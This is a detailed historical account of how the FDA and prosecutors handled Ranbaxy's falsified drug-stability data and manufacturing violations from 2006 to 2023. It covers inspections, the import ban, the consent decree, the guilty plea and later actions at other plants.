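In January 2006, Dinesh Thakur, whose tip had led to the inspections, heard from former colleagues that senior managers were camping out at both plants. He warned the FDA of "a massive cover-up effort" to produce documents that inspectors might request. His information was second-hand, and Eban, who reports the warning, does not identify any document that staff forged in those weeks.

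The inspectors arrived on 20 February and stayed for five days. Unlike the team that passed the plant in December 2004, they knew where to look. They found that staff routinely threw away raw data, that a written company procedure allowed staff to discard or disregard data, and that nobody had investigated patients' complaints.

Ranbaxy blamed the wording of the procedure. It told the FDA that it now understood the "negative connotation" of those words, but that it had "never thrown away or ignored" any data. The wording may have been clumsy, but the inspectors had also found gaps in the records, which should have been complete if staff had kept everything. The United States' *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012) says the plant's laboratory records did not include all the data from each test, such as the graphs and charts from the instruments.

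The inspectors' most important discovery was hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators. The samples had been taken out of their storage chambers but not yet tested, according to a letter from the FDA (2009) to Ranbaxy's chief executive, Malvinder Singh. The logbooks did not show which samples were in the refrigerators, how long they had been there, or why. The refrigerators ran at 4°C, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), which summarises the facts Ranbaxy later admitted.

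Eban's account differs slightly and puts unlogged samples in the stability chambers. These may have been the same samples, because the chambers look like large refrigerators, or there may have been unlogged samples in both places.

Managers who expected inspectors to ask for documents could have written them in advance, but hundreds of samples were harder to get rid of. Ranbaxy was still using many of them to produce data for American applications, so throwing them out would have left gaps in its studies.

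A laboratory backlog could explain why the samples were in refrigerators, but not why the company told the FDA that it had tested them on time. The Gold Sheet's *Time Waits for No Lab, Ranbaxy Learns* reported that staff refrigerated samples until the overworked laboratory could test them. The FDA's warning letter of June 2006 also criticised the plant for having too few people to test stability, according to FDAnews (2006).

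According to Skadden's summary, outside consultants had identified Ranbaxy's faults in manufacturing and stability testing in 2003 and 2005, so the inspectors' findings should not have surprised the company. The consultants audited both Paonta Sahib and Dewas, and the summary doesn't separate their findings by plant. But some of the faults may well have existed at Paonta Sahib when the FDA passed it in December 2004.

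### What a false date can hide

A hypothetical batch shows why the dates matter. A company puts tablets in a room-temperature chamber on 1 January and must test some of them after three, six and nine months. The drug loses one percentage point of its labelled strength each month at room temperature, but almost nothing in a refrigerator. The tablets fail if they drop below 90% of their labelled strength.

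The laboratory is short of staff, so it tests all three sets in the first week of October, but the company reports the test dates as 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. The results depend on when someone moved the tablets to the refrigerator.

| Test, as reported | Tested on time | Each set moved to the refrigerator when due | All sets moved to the refrigerator on 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 97% | 97% |
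| 6 months | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| 9 months | 91% | 91% | 97% |
| Apparent trend | Fails after 10 months | Fails after 10 months | No loss after the third month |

If staff moved each set on its due date, the cold preserved the tablets, so the results are about right even though the dates are false. If they moved all three sets on 1 April, the tablets reported as nine months old have aged for only three. The company could then claim a two-year shelf life for a drug that fails after ten months.

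A reviewer at FDA headquarters would see three results three months apart but would not know about the refrigerator. An inspector at a plant could check the storage log to see whether staff had moved the tablets on time, but Paonta Sahib had no such log, so even an honest employee could not have shown afterwards how long each sample had aged.

Late testing also delays the discovery of failures. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within three working days of learning that a batch on the market has failed its specifications. In the invented case, if an impurity had exceeded its limit in March, a test on 1 April would have revealed it. Because the company tested late, it would not have learned of the failure until October, after patients had taken the tablets for another six months. Any three-month result it sent the FDA in the summer, before the laboratory had tested anything, would have been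 made up.

### Ranbaxy counts its own errors

The inspectors found the refrigerators, but Ranbaxy supplied most of the figures about what had gone wrong. On 22 February, the third day of the visit, the company found 239 samples in the refrigerators that it was using to produce data for American applications. It then checked its stability data with help from an outside consultant, whose name is blacked out in the FDA letter. The consultant was probably Parexel, an American firm that Ranbaxy hired in 2006. Business Standard's *One-month relief for Ranbaxy* says Parexel audited the plant's stability data, and Scrip counted 12 Parexel audit reports on Paonta Sahib after the inspection.

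Ranbaxy's lawyer sent the FDA the results in July 2007, seventeen months after the inspectors had left.

| What Ranbaxy examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| 67 refrigerated samples on a list from August 2006 | Estimated time in the cold: 2 to 201 days |
| 171 test reports, covering 129 of the 239 samples | Wrong test dates in all 171, and 122 instances of wrong values |
| Pending applications (the FDA withheld the number) | 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in test results |
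| 15 approved applications | 1,676 errors in dates, results and packaging |

Ranbaxy had no clear records of how long the samples spent in the refrigerator, so it had to estimate the times, and the check found 13 of its estimates wrong. Its longest estimate was 201 days, compared with about 185 days for the three-month tablets in the invented batch. Many of the 67 samples came from exhibit batches.

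The 15 approved applications contained an average of about 112 errors each. The error rate is unknown because the FDA's letter does not include the total number of entries. The letter also omits how many of the wrong results made a drug look better than it was. That count would help distinguish carelessness from deception, since careless copying should produce errors in both directions, while deliberate errors would mostly favour the company. The dates are harder to excuse as carelessness, because they were wrong in all 171 reports.

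The laboratory had run some tests weeks or months after the reported dates. In many cases, it had run the tests reported for different intervals, such as three, six and nine months, on the same day or within a few days of each other.

Ranbaxy also reported that all 129 samples had met their specifications. This claim is less trustworthy than the error counts, because the company had an interest in saying that its drugs were sound but no interest in exaggerating its mistakes. The check did not cover the other 110 samples because they belonged to studies Ranbaxy had discontinued. Like the audits Paul Vogel had criticised in 1990, it relied on the company's own records. It compared reports with the laboratory's raw data, so it could not reveal false entries in that data.

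### Corrections that disagreed

Ranbaxy's corrections gave the FDA more evidence against the company. In August 2006 Ranbaxy sent corrected test dates for fluconazole, an antifungal drug, and ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic. Afterward, it kept using the false dates in its annual reports on the same drugs. The company knew by then that the dates were wrong, although poor communication between departments might explain why it kept using them.

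Ranbaxy also gave the FDA two corrected versions of the same reports on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. In the July 2007 version, it reported that some room-temperature samples had spent up to 116 days in the refrigerator. The version in an annual report that November did not mention refrigeration, and some of its test dates and results were different. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each version.

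Ranbaxy had sent the first version to FDA staff who oversee manufacturing and the second to the generic drugs office, so no one could see the conflict without comparing the two.

One correction showed that a batch of a new drug had failed a test because an impurity exceeded its limit. Ranbaxy had reported in its application to sell the drug, whose name the FDA blacked out, that the impurity was within the limit. In June 2007 Ranbaxy told the FDA that none of its corrections affected its conclusions about the drug's stability, but in the same document it withdrew one type of packaging because of the 18-month stability results. The FDA concluded that the failed test would have changed the conclusion if Ranbaxy had kept that packaging.

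### Two visits to Dewas

The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's Dewas plant from 27 February to 2 March 2006, just after inspecting the one at Paonta Sahib. Company emails from 2005 suggest that Dewas had many problems for inspectors to find. That year, applications for 22 important products made there needed routine updates in at least one country. According to Eban, the head of the plant's stability group wrote that "Data is not available for any of the products".

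The inspectors left a Form 483 with six observations, including incomplete test records and poor investigations of failed batches. Deborah Autor, who ran the compliance office at the FDA's drug centre, later told reporters that these problems had not been significant at the time (FDA, *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs*, 2008).

Inspectors returned on 28 January 2008 and stayed for 16 days instead of four. Dewas made other drugs alongside penicillins and related antibiotics, which can cause allergic reactions in some people even in small amounts. Workers who took samples walked freely between the buildings. Inspectors saw staff with powder on their gowns touch a bag that was then loaded onto equipment allowed into areas where the company made unrelated drugs.

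Inspectors also found problems with the records. For some products, staff had not recorded how much of each inactive ingredient they used, and the quality unit had approved the batch records anyway. Four batches of a sterile ingredient had failed sterility tests. Ranbaxy wrote in its investigation report that it had fully identified the microbes from all four, but it had not done so for one. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) on Dewas noted that the faults in record-keeping and investigations were similar to those on the 2006 list.

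Conditions at the plant may have worsened in the two years between inspections, but the second team also had four times as long to inspect it, and its letter suggests that several of the old problems had persisted. The FDA later changed its view of the first visit. According to Skadden, the criminal charge of selling adulterated drugs, to which Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013, was based partly on violations documented at Dewas in 2006.

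In its 2012 complaint, the government accused Ranbaxy of inventing stability data at Dewas, an accusation that the warning letter on the 2008 visit had not made. The government alleged that in at least 19 instances, across five applications, Ranbaxy had reported stability results when it had no samples to test, that in 110 other instances it had not tested samples at the reported times, and that for at least 89 batches the real tests came between one and 18 months late.

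The FDA raised these concerns with Ranbaxy at a meeting in April 2011, more than five years after its inspectors first went to Dewas with Thakur's information. Inspectors can see powder on a gown by watching people work, but to find out that a result was reported when there was no sample to test, they have to check it against the stock of samples. The 2006 team had four days to inspect the whole plant.

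### Signatures and the gate log

In March 2008 an FDA investigator, Jose Hernandez, and a chemist, Susanna Ford, spent five days on a pre-approval inspection of Batamandi, a unit at Paonta Sahib under the same managers. Ranbaxy had already sent the FDA the records of the exhibit batches.

On a batch record, one worker signs for carrying out a step and another for checking it. Cleaning records also need a second signature, because residue left in a machine can contaminate the next drug. Hernandez and Ford compared the signatures with the log in which guards at the gate recorded everyone who entered and left. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) on Batamandi describes 21 instances in which the two conflicted, some of them covering several dates:

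- In 14 instances, the person who signed for checking that equipment was clean had not entered the unit that day.
- In four instances, a supervisor who was absent had initialled manufacturing steps as checked. One of these records covered six dates.
- In three instances, workers had initialled steps as carried out by them, but the log showed that they had left before the work took place.

Ranbaxy replied that the log was not meant to be an accurate record of who was in the building. In the same paragraph, it used the log to show that one employee had been present on all the other days the employee had signed. The FDA pointed out the contradiction.

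The company's explanations for the other cases were no better. It admitted that one employee had been absent but gave no reason for the signatures. It said another had believed that a checker didn't need to be present, and had asked a colleague to bring the records to the main Paonta Sahib plant for signing. That colleague was one of the workers who had signed for steps after leaving the building. Ranbaxy said it had interviewed the workers in the last three cases and established that they had been present, but it sent the FDA no record of the interviews.

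The signatures indicated to the FDA that a second person had watched the work, but often nobody had. The tablets may still have been fine, and a supervisor may honestly have misunderstood the rules, but the timing made that excuse harder to accept. Ranbaxy had made these exhibit batches in July and August 2006, within weeks of receiving a warning letter about the records at Paonta Sahib. Its own quality unit had reviewed the batch records, in which every box was signed, and found nothing wrong.

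The gate log was useful because the guards who kept it had no reason to make it match the batch records. Delivery records had exposed Bolar and Halsey in the same way. Someone forging a batch record has to account for every other record that might contradict it, including those unrelated to drug manufacturing.

Ranbaxy withdrew the application and rewrote its procedure to require checkers to be where the work was done. The new procedure also let staff write entries on blank paper if the official form was not available and copy them onto the form later. The FDA rejected this because it would have allowed the plant to make drugs without an approved batch record. It would also have made it easier to change the record of what had happened.

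### Why passing tests did not settle the matter

The FDA tested many Ranbaxy products from both plants between February and May 2006. The agency announced an import ban on 17 September 2008. On that day's press call, Autor said that all the samples had met their specifications and that the agency had seen no evidence of defects. When a reporter asked why the FDA was taking such a drastic step if the drugs were good, Autor replied that the sampling gave "some assurance" about quality, but that the manufacturing problems had become serious enough to stop imports.

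The FDA's position was consistent, because chemists can test only a small number of tablets, and testing destroys them. For the rest, patients depend on the company to make every batch the same way and keep honest records. FDA officials could not say on the call how many samples they had tested. Eban reports that the agency tested close to 100 during its criminal investigation, which is few for a company that sold dozens of products in the United States.

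A single test also can't show how a drug will age. An FDA chemist who tested the hypothetical tablets after six months would have measured 94% and passed them, but they would have failed five months later. To predict that, the chemist would have needed reliable results from several dates, and Ranbaxy had falsified its results.

Patients' reports of side effects would not have been enough to identify weak drugs. A reporter on the call suggested that people taking a weak drug might never notice. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, called this a good question and said it was why the agency measured the amount of drug in the pills.

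Autor's statement that every sample had passed is also open to doubt. Eban reports that inspectors took samples of Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of the acne drug isotretinoin, during the February 2006 visit, and that tests showed it degrading long before its expiry date. The Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006) supports this, reporting that the FDA's analysis of isotretinoin found "lower potencies in these batches" before they expired.

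Both statements could be literally true. A drug can lose strength faster than it should and still test just above its limit, like the invented tablets at nine months. Autor may also have meant different samples. But reporters who heard that everything had passed would not have guessed that the FDA's own chemists had found a problem with one of Ranbaxy's best-selling drugs in the United States.

Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method, which it said was inaccurate. Laboratories do sometimes get different results from the same drug because they use different methods. But in January 2003 Ranbaxy learned that a batch of Sotret had failed its own laboratory's test of how well the drug dissolved after storage in harsh conditions. It went on distributing that batch in the United States for another 13 months, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. That test didn't measure potency,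 so the failure doesn't prove that the FDA's method was right.

Ranbaxy promised to test Sotret again and submitted new data, which the FDA approved, but the problem returned. In July 2009 the company recalled 1,303 cartons of isotretinoin. It called this a precaution and said the capsules were unlikely to harm anyone, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ranbaxy pulls batch of acne drug in US* (2009). Eban says the drug was again degrading faster than it should.

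Ranbaxy also admitted in 2013 that the Sotret it made in 2005 and 2006 included adulterated batches. Under American law, a drug is adulterated if the company broke GMP rules in making it, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The admission is therefore weaker evidence of what was in the capsules than the failed test of 2003 and the FDA's analysis of 2006.

Like Sotret, the epilepsy drug gabapentin had problems that Ranbaxy knew about. Between June and August 2007, the company learned that some batches were failing their specifications, contained unknown impurities and would not last until their expiry dates. It did not tell the FDA or begin a recall until October. That December, inspectors visited its American headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey, and documented that it had missed the three-day deadline for reporting the failures. They also found that it had filed 115 annual reports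 late between 2005 and 2007. The FDA's product tests in early 2006 could not have caught the gabapentin failures, because Ranbaxy discovered them more than a year later.

In February 2009, after the FDA had concluded that Ranbaxy falsified stability data, Autor said the agency had still found no sign that this had affected the drugs' safety or effectiveness (Ghose, *Ranbaxy falsified drug data*). The FDA had advised patients to keep taking their Ranbaxy medicines because stopping treatment suddenly could be dangerous.

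David Nelson, the congressional investigator who had worked on the 1989 scandal, told Eban that his team asked the inspectors who had gone to India whether they would take a Ranbaxy drug. By his count, all eight said they never would.

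## From findings to import ban, consent decree and guilty plea, 2006 to 2023

Ranbaxy kept selling drugs in the United States while the FDA and prosecutors investigated it. The FDA did not stop any of the company's drugs at the border until September 2008, 37 months after Thakur's first message, and Ranbaxy did not plead guilty until May 2013. Each government action applied only to certain plants or applications, so Ranbaxy always had other products to sell.

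| Date | Months since the tip | Action | What it stopped | What Ranbaxy could still sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 6 | Inspections of Paonta Sahib and Dewas | Nothing | Everything |
| June 2006 | 10 | Warning letter on Paonta Sahib | In principle, approval of new drugs from that plant | Everything on the market, and new drugs from other plants |
| September 2008 | 37 | Import alert on both plants | Imports of about 30 drugs | Stock already in the country, acyclovir capsules, drugs from other plants |
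| February 2009 | 42 | Application Integrity Policy at Paonta Sahib | Review of applications with data from that plant | Drugs outside the import alert |
| January 2012 | 77 | Consent decree | Production for the US market at both plants until the FDA cleared them | Drugs from other plants, including generic Lipitor |
| May 2013 | 93 | Guilty plea | No sales | The same as before the plea |

FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning letter sent to Ranbaxy's office in Princeton, New Jersey, in October 2002, almost three years before the tip.

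### Approvals after the tip

In its warning letter of 15 June 2006, the FDA told Ranbaxy that it would recommend withholding approval of any new application that named the Paonta Sahib plant as the manufacturer until the plant corrected its violations. Drugs already on the market stayed there, and applications from Ranbaxy's other plants could go ahead.

By then, according to Eban, Ranbaxy had won six new approvals in the nine months since Thakur contacted the FDA. That spring Edwin Rivera-Martinez, the official who had answered Thakur, wrote that the FDA was "under a lot of pressure" to approve Ranbaxy's copy of pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, because the brand's exclusive rights ended that Thursday. The FDA agent handling the case told Thakur that proving even half of the allegations would bring down the whole company, and that "to lose on a technicality would be a crime in itself." The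 agent's caution was reasonable, but while the FDA gathered its proof, it kept allowing new Ranbaxy drugs onto the market. Of the 30 drugs in the 2008 import alert, the FDA had approved 11 after hearing from Thakur.

The FDA also broke its own rules by tentatively approving two Ranbaxy generics in 2008, a copy of the stomach drug Nexium on 5 February and a copy of the antiviral Valcyte on 20 June. Tentative approval means that a generic meets every requirement and that only a patent or someone else's exclusive rights keep it off the market. Both applications named the Paonta Sahib plant, which did not meet the requirements. In a November 2014 letter, the FDA admitted that it had "erred" and said it might have made the same mistake with other Ranbaxy applications.

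The dates suggest that reviewers may have hurried to meet a deadline and overlooked the plant's status. The first company to file loses its claim to six months of exclusive sales if it doesn't get tentative approval within 30 months. The FDA had received the Nexium application exactly 30 months before it acted, and the Valcyte application had a week left. But according to the FDA's letter, the generic drugs office's own routing form from 5 February gave the status as "withhold", so the information seems to have been available to the staff who approved the application.

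### Drugs at the border and drugs on the shelf

Under an import alert, the FDA detains a company's shipments at the border. If the company can't show that they meet American requirements, it must send them back or destroy them. FDA officials explained on a press call about the ban that the agency used this tool because it had no legal power over a factory in India.

The ban did not cover drugs that Ranbaxy sold outside the United States. Some of these drugs came from the same two plants and had FDA approval for PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. The FDA told WHO and the officials running PEPFAR about its concerns, but left them to decide what to do.

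The agency made an exception for acyclovir capsules, an antiviral drug, because Ranbaxy was the only company supplying them in the United States. It planned to ask the company to show, batch by batch, that it had made the capsules under proper control. For every other drug in the alert, the FDA had checked that competitors could make enough.

The FDA did not ask for a general recall. Officials said they had no reason to think the drugs already in the country were unsafe. David Nelson, the congressional investigator, thought this indefensible and told Eban that FDA policy called for a recall of all Ranbaxy's drugs and a new application for each.

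The FDA had banned new shipments because it did not trust how the two plants made drugs, yet it left tablets from the same production lines in American pharmacies. A general shortage could not explain the decision not to recall them, since the agency had just said that other companies could meet demand, though replacing all the stock at once would have been harder than replacing future shipments. The best argument against a recall was that the samples had passed the FDA's tests, but the Sotret results showed that this was not true of every drug.

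### Why the ban took three years

A reporter on the press call asked why the FDA had waited so long after its first warning letter. Deborah Autor, the FDA's head of drug compliance, said the problems of June 2006 had not been serious enough to justify an import alert. The agency had met with the company several times to help it correct them. Inspectors then found worse problems in early 2008, and Ranbaxy's replies that spring did not satisfy the FDA.

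This explains the timing of the September 2008 warning letters, but the FDA already had strong evidence of false data. Its inspectors had found the refrigerated samples in February 2006, and Ranbaxy had sent its own count of thousands of errors in July 2007. The FDA took another 19 months to apply its integrity policy to Paonta Sahib. It may have spent some of that time checking Ranbaxy's corrections, which contradicted one another.

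The FDA also lacked some of the evidence. In November 2006 Malvinder Singh, by then Ranbaxy's chief executive, led a delegation to FDA headquarters to ask the agency to resume approving drugs from Paonta Sahib. The regulators refused and asked for the audits by Ranbaxy's consultant, Parexel. Ranbaxy claimed that the audits were confidential, and the meeting ended without agreement. In July 2008 federal prosecutors in Baltimore asked a court to make the company hand over the audit documents.

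Ranbaxy had hired Parexel to examine its problems, so the reports might have saved the FDA a lot of work. Companies may be less willing to commission frank audits if regulators can demand the results, but Ranbaxy was asking the FDA to trust its corrections while withholding its own consultant's findings.

The criminal investigation ran alongside the FDA's regulatory work. On 14 February 2007, armed FDA agents searched Ranbaxy's American headquarters in Princeton and took its computers. Autor said the criminal case was separate and had not affected the timing of the import alert.

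It did affect what Congress knew. When Nelson heard about the search, he called the FDA, and staff there said they could not tell him what it was about. He recalled that an assistant commissioner then assured him it did not concern drug quality or manufacturing. Nelson assumed it was about accounting fraud and set the matter aside for more than a year.

But prosecutors alleged in their July 2008 motion that Ranbaxy's violations at Paonta Sahib were still putting adulterated and misbranded drugs on the American market. Nelson said the FDA had "deceived the committee", and a House subcommittee began investigating why the agency had not acted. The import alert came about two months later. Congress may have hastened it, although by then the FDA also had the 2008 inspection reports and Ranbaxy's replies. An FDA spokesperson told Eban that the agency had "acted appropriately within the scope of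 its authority" on the evidence it had at the time.

### Making Ranbaxy prove its data

On 25 February 2009 the FDA applied its Application Integrity Policy to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant. The agency told Ranbaxy it had found "untrue statements of material fact" in the company's applications, according to Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy’s Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*. The FDA would ordinarily stop reviewing any application containing data from the plant, including new ones.

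The burden of proof had shifted to Ranbaxy. Its shares fell 18%, and Singh stepped down within three months. But the policy did not cover Dewas or cancel Ranbaxy's existing approvals.

Ranbaxy's handling of its acne drug Sotret shows the danger of relying on new data from the same company. Ranbaxy had promised to be entirely open with the FDA about retesting the drug. In October 2008, a month after the import alert, it bought 12 boxes of a competitor's version. Because the drug can cause birth defects, every sale must go through an FDA reporting programme, but Ranbaxy did not report this one. A pharmacist delivered the boxes to an employee's home, another employee carried them to London, and a senior regulatory executive took them to India in a suitcase.

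A company lawyer who learned of the purchase in February 2009 reported it to the top American executives, who said to drop the matter. The lawyer instead wrote a memo for the files. Eban could not establish the purpose of the boxes, or of the brand-name drugs that executives had carried to India earlier, but the secrecy is hard to explain. The FDA accepted the new Sotret data, and the recall followed in July 2009.

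### Generic Lipitor

Ranbaxy's most valuable application was for its copy of Lipitor, on which it held first-to-file rights. It had proposed to make the drug at an Indian plant that the FDA later barred. The agency let Ranbaxy move production to an American plant that was not under investigation, and gave final approval in November 2011.

An FDA spokesman told Eban that the agency had to judge each application by the plant involved, and that Ranbaxy's data problems had occurred at other plants. That approach was fair to the American plant, but it makes less sense when senior managers oversee the fraud. Kumar had reported that Ranbaxy had false data for products sold in more than 40 countries.

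The approval also weakened the government's position in its talks with Ranbaxy. The FDA had sent the company a draft consent decree in August 2010. Ranbaxy's lawyers took six months to reply, and the FDA sent what it called its final position three months after that. Ranbaxy signed on 20 December 2011, the month after it received the approval it most wanted.

The decree required audits of applications for which Ranbaxy had ever submitted data from Paonta Sahib or Dewas, even if the company had since replaced the data. This might have included its application for generic Lipitor, even with production moved to America, so the parties stated in the decree that the application was not affected.

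In November 2012 Ranbaxy recalled millions of its generic Lipitor pills after finding tiny glass particles in some of them. The FDA let the company resume sales the following March and said the recall was unrelated to its approval of the drug.

### How the consent decree worked

The U.S. Department of Justice called the decree "unprecedented in its scope" in *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the government's allegations. Three executives were also defendants, but two of them took their posts in 2010, after the events in the complaint.

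The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2012) barred Ranbaxy from making drugs for the American market at Paonta Sahib and Dewas until an independent expert had certified the plants and the FDA had cleared them. It also extended the ban to PEPFAR drugs covered by the affected applications, even if the company never meant to sell them in the United States, which the import alert could not do.

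Ranbaxy also had to pay for a data integrity expert with no other financial ties to the company. The expert had to send every report to the FDA and Ranbaxy at the same time, so Ranbaxy could not withhold an audit as it had withheld Parexel's. The expert also had to tell the agency within 15 days about any dispute with the company and meet privately with FDA officials on request.

Before auditing applications, the expert had to interview employees who had worked at the plants around the time of the false data, and make diligent efforts to find those who had left. Paul Vogel had urged Par to do much the same in 1990.

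If the audit of an application found an untrue statement that could have affected the FDA's decision, Ranbaxy had to withdraw the application. If the audit found lesser irregularities, the FDA decided whether they formed a pattern serious enough to require withdrawal. Paonta Sahib applications were an exception if Ranbaxy had replaced all the false data in them before 25 February 2009. Any application still unaudited after four years would lapse.

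Ranbaxy could also avoid an audit by giving up an application within 90 days, provided it never applied for that drug again. By August 2012, the FDA had withdrawn 27 approvals at the company's request, according to *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012). Some of these drugs may have had genuine data but not enough sales to justify an audit, so the number is a poor measure of the extent of the fraud.

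The audits were weaker for data from outside laboratories. The expert had to check the records Ranbaxy held and how it had handled them, but did not have to visit the laboratory. An audit could therefore miss invented patients at a contractor such as Vimta, unless Ranbaxy's own files contained evidence of them.

To check future submissions, Ranbaxy had to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States. Its head could block any application and had to certify that the data in each one were accurate and complete. Every employee who had produced or processed the data had to sign a certification too. The company also had to run a hotline where staff could report possible violations, anonymously if they wished.

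The decree also let FDA inspectors arrive without notice, interview employees and copy records. If they found violations at any other Ranbaxy plant, the agency could add that plant to the decree. The FDA could also order the company to stop production or begin a recall within five business days, and in an urgent case Ranbaxy had to obey before challenging the order in court.

Ranbaxy could owe up to $3 million for each new untrue statement, capped at $30 million a year. It also gave up its claim to six months of exclusive sales on three pending generics, and could lose its claims on others if it missed deadlines. A single successful launch could bring in far more than $30 million, so losing exclusivity was probably the stronger deterrent.

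### The guilty plea

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary, Ranbaxy USA, pleaded guilty to seven felonies. One was for selling adulterated drugs, two were for failing to report problems to the FDA, and four were for making false statements. HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) called it the largest drug safety settlement yet with a generic manufacturer.

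Ranbaxy's criminal penalties came to $150 million, made up of a $130 million fine and a $20 million forfeiture. Ranbaxy and the government had agreed that the company gained $100 million from its crimes, which put the fine at the low end of the range under federal sentencing rules, as Skadden noted. A further $350 million settled civil claims that government health programmes had paid for substandard drugs. State governments received $118.2 million of this.

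Thakur had filed a civil suit on the government's behalf in April 2007, under a law that gives whistle-blowers a share of what the government recovers. His share was about $48.6 million, paid from the federal part of the civil settlement.

The criminal charges were much narrower than Kumar's findings. The false statements were in annual reports from 2006 and 2007 on the stability of four antibiotics, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). No charge concerned faked bioequivalence tests or the AIDS drugs, although Thakur's suit had alleged false data on those drugs. Prosecutors may have chosen the stability reports because false statements in them were easiest to prove, since Ranbaxy had corrected many test dates itself.

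Investigators had questioned Ranbaxy executives passing through American airports, but prosecutors charged none of them. An executive vice-president at Bolar, by contrast, had gone to prison for four years. Lawyers at the firm Skadden wrote in Law360 that under the 1992 Act the plea should lead to a compulsory ban on generic applications, but that its practical effect was unclear. The wider company kept winning FDA approvals, including one in September 2014 for its version of the antibiotic minocycline.

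### Mohali and Toansa

The consent decree let the FDA add more plants, and the first it added was at Mohali, in the Indian state of Punjab. Inspectors had issued Forms 483 there in September and December 2012. On 12 September 2013 the agency added the plant to the decree and also issued an import alert.

The FDA then acted much faster at Toansa, a plant in the same state that made active ingredients. Inspectors finished their visit on 11 January 2014. They had found that staff retested raw materials, intermediate products and finished ingredients that had failed a test, in order to get an acceptable result, and neither reported nor investigated the failures. Retesting can be legitimate if the first test went wrong, but the laboratory has to find out why.

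The FDA stopped Toansa's supplies twelve days after the inspection ended. At Mohali it had taken a year from the first Form 483, and at Paonta Sahib nearly 31 months from the end of the 2006 inspection. The decree allowed the FDA to act quickly, but the agency had the same powers at Mohali and still took longer. The evidence of hidden failures at Toansa may have made the decision easier.

Healthcare Packaging's *FDA prohibits Ranbaxy’s Toansa, India facility from producing and distributing drugs* reports that the order also covered finished drugs made with Toansa ingredients, including those from Ranbaxy's Ohm Laboratories in New Jersey. The FDA reserved the right to make exceptions if patients faced a shortage of a necessary medicine, as it had for acyclovir.

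The Office of Data Reliability had to audit applications from Toansa, among other plants, before submission. But the office's main task was to check what Ranbaxy sent to the FDA, while staff at Toansa were hiding failed results in everyday production. Even a diligent review of new applications might not have uncovered the hidden results.

### Taking back approvals in court

On 4 November 2014 the FDA rescinded the two tentative approvals it had given by mistake in 2008. It also ruled that Ranbaxy had lost its claim to six months of exclusive sales of generic Valcyte, because without the mistake the company would have missed the 30-month deadline.

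Ranbaxy sued, arguing among other things that the FDA could not refuse tentative approval over manufacturing violations and had no authority to revoke an approval once given. The court rejected all of Ranbaxy's arguments, according to Robins Kaplan's *Ranbaxy Labs v. Burwell*. But the judge criticised the FDA for granting the approvals and then waiting more than six years to correct the error, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015).

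The delay mattered to competitors because a company with first-to-file rights can delay generic makers that filed later. Mylan, which had complained about unfair delays in the 1980s, tried to end Ranbaxy's exclusive claim to a generic version of the blood-pressure drug Diovan. The FDA had decided in September 2012 that Ranbaxy could keep the claim despite missing the deadline for tentative approval, and a judge upheld that decision (Karst, 2013, *FDA and Ranbaxy Prevail in Dispute Over Generic DIOVAN 180-Day Exclusivity*). Ranbaxy did not get final approval for its version until 2014.

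Drug purchasers later sued Ranbaxy and its new owner, Sun Pharma. They alleged that Ranbaxy had used false applications to secure exclusive rights to copies of Diovan, Nexium and Valcyte, and that they had overpaid as a result. The companies argued that FDA letters from 2012 and 2014 proved that fraud had not induced the tentative approvals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts rejected this reading of the letters in *In re Ranbaxy Generic Drug Application Antitrust Litigation* (2021). The judge called it "misguided", according to *Sun and Ranbaxy Facing January Trial as Federal Judge Denies Summary Judgment*, an account by the purchasers' lawyers, Hagens Berman.

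The ruling allowed the case to go to trial, but no jury decided whether Ranbaxy had obtained its approvals by fraud. The companies settled for $485 million (Fierce Pharma's *Sun Pharma forks over $485M to settle long-running legal battle*), nearly as much as Ranbaxy had agreed to pay the government in 2013. The court gave the settlement final approval in September 2022, according to Cohen Milstein's *In re Ranbaxy Generic Drug Application Antitrust Litigation*.

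### Mohali under Sun Pharma

Sun Pharma, another Indian company, completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in March 2015 and became subject to the consent decree. In March 2017 the FDA allowed the Mohali plant to resume production for the American market, three and a half years after stopping it. The plant remained under the decree, and inspectors returned in August 2022.

They found several problems, which FDA described in its *Consent Decree Correspondence / Non-Compliance Letter* (2023). Some batches of clonazepam, a drug for seizures and panic disorder, contained traces of clozapine, an antipsychotic that the plant had made on the same equipment. Sun had not found the source of the contamination. It had also rejected 17 batches of ranolazine, a heart drug, after they failed dissolution tests, but kept making the drug without fixing the process.

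The inspectors also checked water sampling records. An employee had recorded taking samples at times when badge records placed that employee in another building. Hernandez and Ford had used the same method 14 years earlier, when they compared signatures with the gate log at Batamandi in 2008.

In 2020 the chief data reliability officer received reports through the hotline that employees had backdated records. The officer interviewed the people accused and arranged training. The FDA found the investigation inadequate because the officer had not questioned several of the staff who reviewed records or established the extent of the backdating. Another report that year, about a similar incident, had not led to a thorough investigation either.

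In its letter of 4 May 2023, the FDA ordered Sun to hire an independent expert to watch the production and testing of every drug Mohali made for the United States. For at least 12 months, Sun could not release a batch for the American market until the expert had checked its raw data and certified it. Das reported in Business Standard that Sun paused shipments while it put these measures in place.

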